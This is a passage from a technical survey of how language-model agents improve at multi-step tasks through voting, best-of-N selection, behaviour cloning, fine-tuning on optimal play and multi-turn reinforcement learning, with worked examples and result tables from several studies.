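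Their remedy, CATTS (Confidence-Aware Test-Time Scaling), calls the arbiter only when the candidates disagree. One version uses the margin $\Delta$, the share of votes for the leading action minus the share for the runner-up, and calls the arbiter if $1-\Delta$ is above a threshold. With five samples and a threshold of 0.5, a 4–1 vote stands, because its margin is 0.6. A 3–2 vote has a margin of only 0.2 and goes to the arbiter. The other version uses the entropy of the votes,

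$$H=-\sum_a p(a)\log p(a),$$

where $p(a)$ is the share of votes for action $a$. Entropy is zero when all the samples agree and rises as the votes spread out. The arbiter then decides about half of the steps.

CATTS scored at best 47.9% on WebArena-Lite and 32.0% on Online-Mind2Web. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of several thresholds tried on the same tasks; the average over all thresholds on WebArena-Lite was 45.6%. The largest reported gain, 11.8 points on Online-Mind2Web, is measured against a five-way vote that did worse than a single sample. Compared with a single sample, CATTS gains 9.4 points but uses more than five times as many tokens. It still samples several candidates at every step, so it saves only on arbiter calls.

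CATTS also helped with other models, though the size of the benefit varied. On WebArena-Lite with Qwen3.5-122B, a single sample and five-way voting both scored 34.5%, while CATTS scored 40.6%. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, voting scored 42.2% and CATTS 44.0%.

### A million moves without an error

Voting can achieve far more when every step is easy. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to GPT-4.1-mini received a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned one move and the resulting position. Because no call included the rest of the history, old mistakes could not influence the model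 as they did in the running-sum task.

Their voting rule has no fixed number of samples. The program keeps sampling until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If there is only one competing wrong answer, each way for the right answer to win has a mirror image in which the wrong answer wins, with every vote reversed. The winner always has exactly $k$ more votes than the loser, so the winning sequence is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as its mirror image. The right answer therefore wins with probability

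$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

In the earlier example with $p=0.8$, sampling until one option leads by three votes makes each step 98.5% accurate. This takes about 4.8 samples per step on average, slightly fewer than the fixed vote of five, and raises the chance of completing 20 steps from 30% to 73%. It does better because it stops early on clear cases and uses the saved samples on close ones.

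Slightly increasing the required vote lead can greatly improve the chance of completing a long task without an error. If one reply in a thousand is wrong, a lead of two gives about a 35% chance of making all million moves correctly, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, and the system made every move correctly.

To reduce correlated errors, the program also discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or broke the required format. Such replies were often a sign of confused reasoning, and about one in ten of the replies longer than 700 tokens was wrong. When the program repaired these replies instead of discarding them, the first two votes on a step were both wrong much more often than they would have been if errors were independent. Even with the filter, one step took 18 rounds of voting.

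The Markov property allows this extreme division of labour because the current position contains nearly everything the next call needs. The task also involves no chance or hidden information, and the prompt supplies the strategy, so the experiment tests execution rather than planning.

### One hard step is enough

Whether voting succeeds depends more on how easy each step is than on how short the task is. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applied the same kind of voting to Checkers Jumping, in which two groups of $n$ pieces on a line swap places by sliding and jumping. The solution takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves. The prompt again contained the strategy. The table gives success rates for OpenAI's o4-mini.

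| Pieces per side | Moves | One sample per move | Voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Voting failed on fewer than 200 moves because the errors were concentrated in a few positions, where the model chose the wrong move more than half the time. It was almost always right elsewhere. If the model chooses the right move with probability $p=0.4$ on one step, that move reaches a three-vote lead first only 23% of the time, and requiring a larger lead lowers that chance further.

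LEAD lets the model look further ahead when a position seems hard. It first samples the next move several times and accepts it if all the samples agree. If they differ, it samples eight-move sequences from both the current position and the one before, and discards those that contradict the move already made. It then votes on the current move using the remaining sequences. Planning several moves ahead can expose a mistake that isn't visible in a single move, but LEAD still accepts a mistake if all the first samples agree on it. Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models struggle in different positions, so votes from a mixture of models might have less correlated errors.

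### Voting once, at the end

Voting can instead happen after the episodes end, if each one produces an answer that a program can compare with the others. In *Aviary*, an early study of this, Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B to use software tools to answer multiple-choice questions about manipulating DNA. A majority vote over 32 episodes raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, to 86%. The first few votes helped most, and using 945 episodes raised accuracy only to 89%. The vote excluded episodes that ended without a definite answer.

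An early mistake does little harm here if the agent still reaches the right answer, and episodes with quite different steps can produce votes for the same option. Voting added less, about 10 points, when the model answered the same questions without tools. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that episodes with tools vary more, so voting can cancel out more errors.

### Best-of-N needs a good scorer

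Many episodes end in something that is hard to put to a vote, such as an edited program, so best-of-N needs a scorer to choose among them. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20% of its episodes and plays eight. The probability that at least one succeeds (pass@8) is $1-0.8^8=0.83$, but if the harness picks one of the eight at random, its success rate is still 20%. Now suppose a scorer accepts 90% of successful episodes and 10% of failed ones. If the harness picks at random among the accepted episodes, or among all eight if none are accepted, its success rate rises to about 63%.

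More attempts add little beyond this. As their number grows, pass@N approaches 100%, but the success rate approaches the share of accepted episodes that are good,

$$\frac{0.9\times0.2}{0.9\times0.2+0.1\times0.8}=0.69.$$

Cutting the scorer's false acceptance rate from 10% to 1% would raise this limit to 96%, while having the scorer accept every good episode would raise the limit only to 71%. The limit is lower on harder tasks. If the agent succeeds only 2% of the time, the original scorer's limit is 16%, because most of the episodes it accepts are bad.

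Scoring a single action is harder than scoring a finished episode, because an action's value depends on everything that follows it. In square 4 of Frozen Lake, for example, a scorer that rewards visible progress would rank "down" above the much better "left". Choosing correctly requires estimating each action's Q-value. The harness could do this by playing on from each candidate action, but even with perfect play afterwards, it would need about 20 trial games per action for the difference between "down" and "left" to be twice its standard error. It would also need a simulator, which choosing among actions was supposed to make unnecessary.

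*Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) compares the two approaches directly. Its agent, based on GPT-4.1, answered 165 questions from GAIA, a test that requires searching the web and working with files. The agent scored 55.8% with a single attempt, 58.8% when a language model chose the best of four candidates at every step, and 63.0% when the model chose the best of four whole episodes. Choosing at each step did better than choosing among whole episodes on the 26 hardest questions, but only by two questions.

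The selection method mattered as much as what it was applied to. The agent scored 63.0% when the judge was given all four final answers together, compared with 59.4% when each answer was scored separately and 56.8% with a majority vote. At least one of the four attempts was right on 69.1% of questions, so even the best method achieved only about half of the possible gain.

### The gap between finding a solution and choosing it

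*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap across several kinds of work. Its test, General AgentBench, contains 496 tasks in search, programming, reasoning and tool use. Agents always have the tools for all four kinds of task, so they have to work out which tools each task requires. This alone lowered the ten models' average scores by 7% to 31%, compared with tests that offer only the relevant tools.

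Li and colleagues first tried longer episodes. Whenever an agent wanted to finish, the harness told it to continue until the text reached a set length. Most agents improved at first and then levelled off or got worse, and some never improved. Qwen3-235B made significant gains on search tasks up to 112,000 tokens but none between 112,000 and 128,000. Similarly, Shen and colleagues' web agent benefited from a prompt to check its work but became confused after too many such prompts. In Li and colleagues' tests, neither feedback from GPT-5 nor regular summaries of the history removed the plateau, though the feedback raised scores.

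In the same study, going from one to four independent episodes raised pass@K (the same measure as pass@N) by about half on average. But the agents could not reliably tell which episode had succeeded. Voting, comparing episodes in pairs, and having the agent judge each of its own episodes all scored below pass@K, and sometimes scored lower as the number of episodes grew.

Using a stronger model, GPT-5, as the judge did not solve the problem. It generally did worse than the agents judging their own episodes, possibly because a model can follow its own way of working more easily. However, Li and colleagues measured self-judgement by how often an agent recognised its correct episodes. An agent that approved everything would get a perfect score, so some of the apparent advantage could come from leniency, which leads to the false acceptances that limit best-of-N in the worked example.

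### Teams of agents with a reliable verifier

Choosing the best attempt is much easier when a program can score every one. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 12 such tasks, including writing fast code for graphics chips, formalising a mathematical proof and exploiting a known browser flaw. Each agent, based on Qwen3.8-27B, worked for 12 hours in its own sandbox and could have its solutions scored as it went, but only the best solution counted.

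If scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best of $N$ independent attempts is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max_i X_i]=\mu+\sigma a_N,\qquad a_N\approx\sqrt{2\ln N}\ \text{ for large } N.$$

The exact value of $a_N$ is 1.54 for ten attempts and 2.51 for a hundred, so the last 90 attempts add less than the first ten. In the experiments, 50 agents achieved 81% to 100% of the improvement that 100 agents did.

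Raising the average score can therefore improve the best score more than adding attempts does. Wang and colleagues put agents into teams of ten that shared notes on a forum, with no manager. On one task, classifying the nodes of a graph, single agents averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula gives an expected best score of about 82 for a hundred separate agents and 92 for ten teams, a gain of 13%, compared with a measured gain of 17%.

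Ten teams of ten beat a hundred separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. They also beat a single team of a hundred on all four tasks where the researchers tried one, probably because members of a large team copy each other and converge on one solution. The size of the advantage is uncertain because each task had only 10 or 11 teams, so the figure for the best of ten teams comes from little more than one set of ten.

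These results are for the best of many attempts, not the average return. The best attempt matters more than the average in a search for a fast program or a proof, where failed attempts waste only computation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that without a verifier, choosing the best team would be a separate problem.

### When each method pays

How errors are distributed largely determines whether voting on actions or choosing among episodes works better. The table compares two 20-step tasks in which any error causes failure, with enough computation to sample each step five times. The last column assumes that a perfect verifier picks the best of five episodes.

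| Accuracy of a single sample | One episode | Five votes per step | Best of five episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% at every step | 1% | 30% | 6% |
| 99% at 19 steps, 40% at one | 33% | 32% | 87% |

When errors are spread evenly across steps, voting on each action removes most of them before they add up, while best-of-N rarely has an error-free episode to choose. When the difficulty lies in a single step, voting makes the common mistake at that step more likely, but repeated episodes give the model more chances to get past it. Best-of-N therefore helps when the agent succeeds occasionally, the environment can be restarted and the scorer rarely accepts a bad episode. Voting on actions needs no restarts, but the right action has to be the most common one at almost every step, and the harness has to detect when two actions are the same. If the episodes end in answers that can be compared, voting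 on those answers needs restarts but no scorer.

Extra samples also use computation that could go to longer reasoning. Anchan and Sen show that, given a large enough budget, voting is more accurate than a single agent that reasons longer if voting's error rate levels off at a lower value than the single agent's. Voting compares badly when a problem needs a long calculation that short replies cannot complete, as in the running-sum task.

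## Does supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations make a better policy?

Voting and best-of-N can only choose among actions the model already proposes. If the right action is rare among its samples, fine-tuning the model on an expert's actions may work better.

Training a policy to copy an expert's actions is known as *behaviour cloning*. A program records the states $s$ that the expert visits and the actions $a$ that it takes, and training lowers the loss

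$$L(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{expert}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big].$$

Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations applies its usual loss to actions. The loss contains no reward, so training penalizes a mistake equally whether it is fatal or harmless.

If the examples also include the expert's reasoning $z$, the loss per example becomes $-\log p_\theta(z\mid s)-\log p_\theta(a\mid s,z)$. The reasoning is usually far longer than the action, so most of the training goes into predicting the reasoning. Schmied and colleagues made bandit data both with and without reasoning. Without it, the model learns to output only "ACTION=yellow". With it, the model learns to write out each button's count, average reward and UCB score, note that some buttons are still untried, and then choose yellow.

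Acting also differs from answering questions because each action affects the next state, whereas a model trained on worked mathematics solutions gets the same next question however it answered the last one. A cloned policy's own actions can therefore lead it to states that the expert never visited.

### How copying errors grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can cost. Suppose that each step earns between 0 and 1, and that the cloned policy $\pi$ makes a mistake in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states on the expert's path. Over $T$ steps, its return can fall short of the expert's by as much as

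$$J(\pi_{\text{expert}})-J(\pi)\le \varepsilon T^2.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $T=50$, the bound is 25, half the largest possible return. If each mistake lost only the reward for its own step, the expected loss would be $0.01\times50=0.5$.

The loss depends on when the mistakes happen and whether the policy can recover. Suppose that the policy errs 1% of the time at every step, and that after one mistake it is lost and earns nothing more. The expected loss is then

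$$\sum_{t=1}^{50}\big(1-0.99^t\big)\approx10.9.$$

If all the mistakes fall on the first step, a policy with an average error rate of 1% over 50 steps gets that step wrong half the time. It then loses all 50 steps in half of its episodes, or 25 steps per episode on average, which equals the bound.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a condition under which the loss grows only in proportion to the horizon. If the cloned policy has error rate $\varepsilon$ in the states it visits itself, and one wrong action loses at most $u$ in reward when the expert takes over afterwards, the total loss is at most $uT\varepsilon$. With a 1% error rate over 50 steps, the bound would be 1.5 instead of 25 if the expert could always repair a mistake by losing three steps' reward. But a low error rate on the expert's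 path doesn't guarantee a low error rate off it, where the policy has had no examples.

Their algorithm, DAgger, therefore has the learner play and the expert label the states the learner reached with the right actions. The learner then trains again on all the data so far. DAgger did better than earlier methods in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros. But it needs an expert that can give the right action for any state, and a fixed set of recordings doesn't cover every state.

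More recent theory is kinder to plain cloning. Foster, Block and Misra, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), studied the logarithmic loss, the one that language models use. They assume that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and that the learner chooses from a set $\Pi$ of policies that includes the expert. With $n$ recorded episodes, the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in an episode is then at most of order $\log|\Pi|/n$, however long the episode is. A departure can't cost more than the whole return $R$, so the expected loss is at most of order

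$$\frac{R\log|\Pi|}{n}.$$

If every step can earn up to 1, then $R=T$ and the loss grows linearly with the horizon. If only the final result counts, the bound doesn't depend on the horizon.

This is consistent with the quadratic bound, which assumes a fixed error rate per step. Longer recordings contain more labelled moves, and a single network used at every step can learn from all of them, which lowers the error rate. Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking robot with horizons of 50 to 500 steps and an Atari game with horizons of 50 to 300. With the same number of recorded episodes, the share of reward lost was no larger in the longer tasks. Quadratic growth can return if the expert acts partly at random, or if the learner needs a separate policy for each step.

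### Fine-tuning on optimal play

Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to imitate optimal policies on a family of small energy-management tasks. The system has ten energy levels, from 0 to 9. Working at level $s$ gives a reward of $s/9$ and lowers the level by one with probability $p$, while charging gives a reward of $-0.02$ and raises the level by one with the same probability. The value of $p$ differs between tasks. The model has three actions because the task includes two identical ways to charge.

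For each training task, a program computed the optimal policy by dynamic programming and recorded 15 episodes. The researchers used between 100 and 3,200 tasks, or 22,500 to 720,000 recorded steps at the longest horizon of 15 steps. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on these records, written as plain text without reasoning, by training a small set of added weights. The loss covered every token, so the model also learned to predict the next state and reward.

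In the test, the model faced new tasks with its weights fixed. Its prompt contained the history so far and two optimal episodes from the same task. The table gives the optimality gap, which is the share of the optimal reward that a policy fails to earn.

| Policy | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 57.6% | 49.6% | 46.4% |
| Same model, prompted only | 15.9% | 31.1% | 43.2% |
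| Network trained from scratch (DPT) | 7% | 26% | 43% |
| Fine-tuned model | 3% | 15% | 15% |

At a horizon of 15 steps, the fine-tuned model covered about two-thirds of the distance from random to optimal performance. With only 100 training tasks, the gap was about 30%. At 5 steps, a few training tasks were enough for good results.

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) learned from the same recorded episodes without any previous training on text. Its poor result suggests that pretraining on text helps, but DPT barely beat random play on a task with ten energy levels, so it may have been a poor fit for this data.

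Zhang and colleagues also tested a partly observed version, in which the model sees the correct energy level with probability $q$ and otherwise a random wrong one. With 10 steps and 3,200 training tasks, the fine-tuned model's gaps were 9%, 10% and 16% for $q=1$, 0.8 and 0.5, and DPT's were 26%, 25% and 22%. At $q=1$ the model always sees the correct level, so the task should be much the same as the ordinary 10-step task, but the fine-tuned model's gap on that task was 15%. Differences of a few points between these settings may therefore come from the training run or other details of the set-up.

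In the ambiguous version, the agent doesn't know which of several models of the task is right. It values an action by mixing the worst and best cases:

$$U(a)=r+\gamma\Big[\alpha\min_m V_m(a)+(1-\alpha)\max_m V_m(a)\Big],$$

where $V_m(a)$ is the expected future value under model $m$ and $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution. With full caution ($\alpha=1$), going from one possible model to five raised the fine-tuned model's gap from 15% to 22% and DPT's from 26% to 37%. With full optimism ($\alpha=0$), the fine-tuned model's gap fell as the number of models grew.

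Fine-tuning carried over to somewhat different tasks. A model trained on tasks with $p$ of at least 0.5 had gaps of only 0%, 6% and 7% at the three horizons when tested on tasks with $p$ between 0.3 and 0.5. Zhang and colleagues point out that these tasks may be easier because the energy level changes less often.

The optimal episodes in the prompt account for part of the success. Replacing them with random play raised the gap at 5 steps from about 3% to 20%, and the gaps at the longer horizons from about 15% to 20%. In Darkroom, a 10 by 10 grid with a hidden goal, the fine-tuned model earned about 95% of the best possible reward on 20 goals that were not in its training data. Its prompt also contained optimal episodes for the same goal, so it could locate the goal from where the expert stopped. In both tasks, the model learned to use an expert's example well, which is easier than working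 out a policy without one.

### Can an attention layer estimate Q-values?

Zhang and colleagues suggest a mechanism. An attention layer is the part of a language model that combines information from different positions in the text. They analyse a simplified layer whose prompt contains $M$ examples, each consisting of a list of numbers $x_i$ that describes a state and an action, together with the optimal Q-value $Q_i$ for that pair. After training, the layer's estimate for a new pair $x$ is

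$$\hat Q(x)=x^\top\Gamma^{-1}\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}Q_i\,x_i\Big).$$

The sum measures how strongly each feature correlates with high Q-values, and the matrix $\Gamma$ corrects for features that tend to occur together. With enough examples, the calculation is close to ordinary linear regression. The layer therefore fits a new regression for every prompt without changing its weights. A policy can then take the action with the highest estimated Q-value.

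The squared error of the estimate has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to $1/M$, where $M$ is the number of examples in the prompt, and the other in proportion to $1/N^2$, where $N$ is the number of examples in each training prompt. If the mean squared error is $\varepsilon_Q$, the policy's total loss over $T$ steps is at most $2T\sqrt{C\varepsilon_Q}$.

The theory's setting differs greatly from the experiment's. The theory assumes that Q-values are a linear function of known features and that the prompt contains the optimal Q-values, whereas the real prompts contained only states, actions and rewards. It covers one linear layer trained to predict Q-values, while Llama-2 has many non-linear layers and was trained to predict tokens. The constant $C$ measures how much worse the estimates become in the states that the policy itself reaches, which is the difficulty that Ross and Bagnell identified,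 and the theory assumes that this deterioration is limited. The bound held in Zhang and colleagues' simulations of the simplified formula, but they did not look for Q-value estimates inside the fine-tuned model. The result shows that attention can estimate Q-values under the theory's assumptions, but not whether Llama-2 does so.

### Numbers that are not text

The energy levels in these tasks are whole numbers from 0 to 9, which are easy to write as text. Many control tasks instead have continuous positions and speeds. A language model processes "3.0" and "15.0" as strings of tokens and has no built-in way to tell which is larger. *DecisionLLM* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving the model the numbers in a different form.

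Their method builds on the Decision Transformer, a small network trained on recorded episodes, good and bad. It learns to predict the recorded action from the recent states, the recent actions and the *return-to-go*, the reward still to come in the episode. At the start of a game, the user sets a target return, and the program subtracts each reward from it as the agent earns it. The network can do better than the average episode in its data because it has learned which actions go with high returns and the user can set a high target.

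DecisionLLM replaces the small network with a Qwen 2.5 model of 0.5, 1.5 or 3 billion parameters:

1. A text prompt describes the task and contains a gap for the recorded steps.
2. Separate linear layers turn each return-to-go, state and action into a vector of the kind that the model normally uses for a token. These vectors fill the gap in order of time, covering the last 20 steps.
3. Another linear layer turns the model's output into a continuous action.
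4. Training adjusts all the weights, including the language model's, to reduce the squared difference between this action and the recorded one.

The main test was Maze2D, in which the agent pushes a ball through a small maze and earns a reward only near the goal. Scores are averages over 100 games, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a reference expert.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| 3B model, numbers as text, no training | 15.8 |
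| 3B model, numbers as text, fine-tuned | 15.9 |
| Decision Transformer, original data | 63.8 |
| Decision Transformer, expanded data | 109.9 |
| DecisionLLM, 0.5B | 130.9 |
| DecisionLLM, 1.5B | 145.2 |
| DecisionLLM, 3B | 142.3 |

Fine-tuning had almost no effect when the numbers were written as text, so most of the improvement came from the encoding. The 1.5B DecisionLLM model leads the original Decision Transformer by 81 points, but leads the version trained on the same expanded data by only 35. DecisionLLM's scores come from the best checkpoint in each run, which favours it, although a separate 3B run scored 141.5 at its final checkpoint.

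A second test, AuctionNet, simulates bidding for advertising space. The 3B model scored 0.398, ahead of the Decision Transformer's 0.313. But ordinary behaviour cloning with a small network scored 0.385, so most of that lead is due to the Decision Transformer's weak result.

Larger language models performed better up to a point. The difference between the 1.5B and 3B models was well within the variation between games, and Lv and colleagues think imitation had nearly reached its best possible performance in this maze. Performance also rose as they increased the training data from 130,000 to 400,000 windows of 20 steps.

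They argue that larger models need more data, because the 3B model did poorly with 130,000 windows from the original recordings and well with the expanded data. But the separate run that scored 141.5 also used only 130,000 windows. Its windows came from a larger pool of recordings, and it trained with smaller batches and therefore more updates. More varied data or longer training could also explain the improvement.

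Data quality had large effects. Removing episodes with almost no reward cut one dataset from 800,000 windows to 130,000 and improved the results. In another experiment, Lv and colleagues recorded the same player with and without random noise added to its actions, and trained the 1.5B model on 260,000 windows of each. The model reached a return of about 220 with the noisy data and 150 with the clean data. Ross and Bagnell's analysis suggests that noise helps because it pushes the player off its usual path, so the recordings show how to get back.

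Starting from pretrained weights also led to higher returns than starting from random ones, even though the pretraining was on text. Lv and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches the network to concentrate on recent information.

### Why the results differ

Duong and colleagues found no clear gain from fine-tuning in their control tasks, and the amount of data is the most obvious difference.

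| Study | Task | Training data | Result of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duong and colleagues | Three control tasks | 500 to 3,000 samples | No clear gain |
| Zhang and colleagues | Energy management, 15 steps | 22,500 to 720,000 steps | Gap of about 30% with the least data, 15% with the most |
| Lv and colleagues | Maze | 130,000 to 400,000 windows | Better than the Decision Transformer |
| Schmied and colleagues | Bandits | 1.6 million steps | About as good as UCB |

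The bandit data contained at least 500 times as many examples as Duong and colleagues used, but a bandit policy needs many examples because its input is a history of noisy rewards, and hardly any two histories are the same. Frozen Lake has only 11 squares where the player makes a decision. If each sample is one move, 3,000 samples would cover each square about 270 times on average. The number of samples therefore probably matters less than whether they include the right action in every square and whether the prompt shows which squares are dangerous.

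Mistakes also do less harm in a bandit than in Frozen Lake, where a slightly inaccurate copy of a good player can fall into a hole. A wrong press in a bandit loses only the difference in expected reward between two buttons, and every button is still available on the next press. Ross and colleagues' $u$ is therefore small, and a slightly inaccurate copy of UCB earns nearly as much as UCB itself.

The successful studies tested their models on tasks very similar to the training tasks: new bandits from the same family, new values of $p$, or the same maze. They show that a language model can learn a policy for one kind of task from enough good examples, but they don't test whether the model becomes better at acting in general.

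Finally, how well a policy imitates an expert can be a poor guide to how much reward it earns. In the energy task, a model that always chose the other charging action would earn exactly the same reward as the expert, despite disagreeing whenever the expert charged. In the taxi task, a network chose an optimal action in nearly every state but still failed to meet the fuel requirement. Duong and colleagues judged fine-tuning largely by the later reward of a separate learner, which can hide an improvement in the language model's own performance.

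## What does reinforcement learning in the environment add?

Reinforcement learning, unlike fine-tuning on demonstrations, lets the model act and changes its weights according to the reward it earns. A mistake therefore matters only as much as it lowers the return. The model also trains on the states its own actions lead to. *Multi-turn reinforcement learning* trains a language model this way on the rewards of whole episodes.

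### One reward for many actions

A model training on mathematics problems receives a reward right after writing a single reply, but in a sequential task it may take dozens of actions before receiving one. The training method then has to determine how much each action contributed to the result, a problem known as *credit assignment*.

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, start from the basic rule, the policy gradient:

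$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\Big],$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the return of episode $\tau$ and $h_t$ is everything in the prompt before action $a_t$. The sum gives the direction that makes the episode's actions more likely, and the return sets how far to move in it. The rule requires no knowledge of how the environment works, but it gives every action in an episode the same credit.

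*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) adds a comparison. The model plays a group of episodes from the same starting point, and each episode $j$ gets an *advantage*

$$A_j=\frac{R_j-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Dilkes and colleagues apply this advantage to every token that the model wrote during the episode. Suppose that the model plays Frozen Lake four times from the same square, with a reward of 1 for the goal and a penalty of 0.5 for an invalid action:

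| Episode | Return | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Bumps into the edge once, then reaches the goal | 1 | +1.61 |
| Makes four good moves, then falls into a hole | 0 | −0.23 |
| Wanders safely until the moves run out | 0 | −0.23 |
| Names one invalid action, then falls into a hole | −0.5 | −1.15 |

The mean return is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.545. The update makes the pointless bump in the first episode more likely and the four good moves in the second less likely. These errors tend to cancel over many groups because good moves turn up more often in successful episodes, but this takes more data when episodes are longer. To limit each update, Dilkes and colleagues stop rewarding a change once it has moved a token's probability by more than 10%, and they penalize the model for drifting far from its original version.

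PPO assigns credit more finely by training a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the value $V$ of each situation. It builds each action's credit from the differences

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(h_{t+1})-V(h_t).$$

If the critic's estimate rises from 0.3 to 0.6 over the four good moves and drops to 0 at the hole, then with $\gamma=1$ the good moves together get a credit of +0.3 and the fatal one gets −0.6. This only works if the critic's estimates are good. Another method, GiGPO, keeps GRPO's comparison between episodes and also compares actions taken from the same state in different episodes.

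### A trained 3B model against an untrained 72B model

Dilkes and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with the whole-episode method on random 4 by 4 Frozen Lake maps without slipping. At each of 700 updates, the model played 100 episodes and learned from 25 of them, mostly those with returns far from the average. Averaged over eight training runs, its reward rose from −0.16 to 0.57. Without this training, the larger Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.38, even with up to 4,096 tokens per reply instead of 200.

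Because invalid actions lose points, better formatting explains part of the small model's improvement, but probably not its lead over the 72B model. Penalties can only lower a score, so the small model's average of 0.57 means it reached the goal in at least 57% of episodes. The 72B model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.48, close to the 0.49 expected if it had reached the goal in 38% of episodes and received no penalties ($\sqrt{0.38\times0.62}=0.49$).

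The trained model also improved on slippery ice, from 0.04 to 0.23, while the 72B model scored 0.09. It did not improve at Snake, a game in which the player steers a growing snake towards apples and away from walls and another snake.

Training on Snake itself was less successful. The average score rose from −2.61 to −1.49, no better than the 72B model's −1.26, and the eight runs varied widely. The best run reached 0.45, while a DQN reached 4.58. The DQN trained on 6 million episodes and the language model on about 70,000, so the comparison is weak evidence of which learns faster.

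Dilkes and colleagues then changed the rules so that the player lost a point for each apple, and explained this in the prompt. The best Snake player did considerably worse than the original model, apparently because training had strengthened its habit of going for the apples and it continued to do so despite the instructions.

### Small trained models in five environments

Xi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, without first showing them demonstrations, in five environments: WebArena, question answering with a search engine, a crafting game (TextCraft), a grid world with written instructions (BabyAI) and simulated science experiments (SciWorld). The table gives scores in percent and includes, for comparison, Qwen2.5-72B without this training and OpenAI's o3, a leading model of 2025.

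| Environment | 3B: before → after | 7B: before → after | Qwen2.5-72B | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 10 → 18 | 10 → 22 | 12 | 34 |
| Search | 14 → 26 | 19 → 34 | 27 | 50 |
| TextCraft | 14 → 75 | 42 → 89 | 77 | 93 |
| BabyAI | 52 → 93 | 67 → 92 | 89 | 94 |
| SciWorld | 1 → 23 | 2 → 51 | 10 | 42 |

The trained 3B model roughly matched or beat the untrained 72B model, and the trained 7B model beat it in every environment. The 7B model's lead on WebArena is five tasks out of only 50. Training helped most in the simulated worlds, where rules are fixed and success is clear, and less on websites and in search.

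These results show that training can make up for a large difference in size, but they don't show that size is unimportant. The 72B model wasn't trained in the environments, and among the models that were, the 7B model beat the 3B model in every environment except BabyAI, where both scored near the top of the scale.

The number of turns allowed during training also affected performance. Search agents with a limit of 10 turns learned quickly and then collapsed, while agents with a limit of 5 levelled off early. Raising the limit gradually worked best, much as Shen and colleagues did with their web agent. With this method, the 7B model reached 57% on SciWorld and 26% on WebArena.

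Some bad behaviors remained after training. On websites, the trained agent sometimes reached the right page and then clicked, hovered and scrolled aimlessly without extracting the answer. In a science task, it had trouble with an experiment and answered from memory instead.

### Harder tasks and finer rewards

Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, varied the difficulty of the task. They used TextWorld, a text adventure in which the player moves between rooms and handles objects to complete a quest. Training with PPO raised a 1.5B model's success rate from 17% to 88% in a world with two rooms and three objects. With eight rooms instead of two, the rate rose from 7% to 68%. With twelve objects instead of three, it rose from 8% to 54%, so keeping track of objects was evidently harder to learn than finding the way. With both eight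 rooms and twelve objects, it rose from 3% to 51%.

In SWE-Gym, a set of real programming tasks, reinforcement learning helped at least as much on hard bugs as on easy ones. Training with GRPO raised an 8B model's score from 4.8% to 7.2% on bugs whose fix took at most eight lines, and from 1.8% to 9.6% on bugs whose fix took more than 31. However, the test set was small and the scores stayed low.

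The form of the reward made a bigger difference. When the model earned a reward only for passing every test, training raised its success rate from 4% to 4.2%. When the reward was the share of tests passed, the rate reached 22%. With tests written by GPT-4.1 instead of the real ones, it reached 9.3%.

The choice of algorithm mattered about as much. On the simple TextWorld quest, PPO raised the 1.5B model's score to 88%, but GRPO raised it only to 18%, hardly above where the model started. Xi and colleagues had good results with GRPO in a similar crafting game, so neither method is always better. A single failed training run is therefore weak evidence that a model can't learn a task.

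Wang and Ammanabrolu also combined demonstrations with practice. A model that imitated 60 expert games and then played 400 of its own succeeded 85% of the time, close to the 88% it reached after 5,000 games of practice without demonstrations. On a harder quest that it had not trained on, the combination scored 59%, compared with 12% for practice alone. However, 100 demonstrations without practice scored 55% on that quest. Results also varied widely (80 demonstrations scored 29%), so the benefit of adding practice to demonstrations is uncertain here.

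### More successes over many attempts

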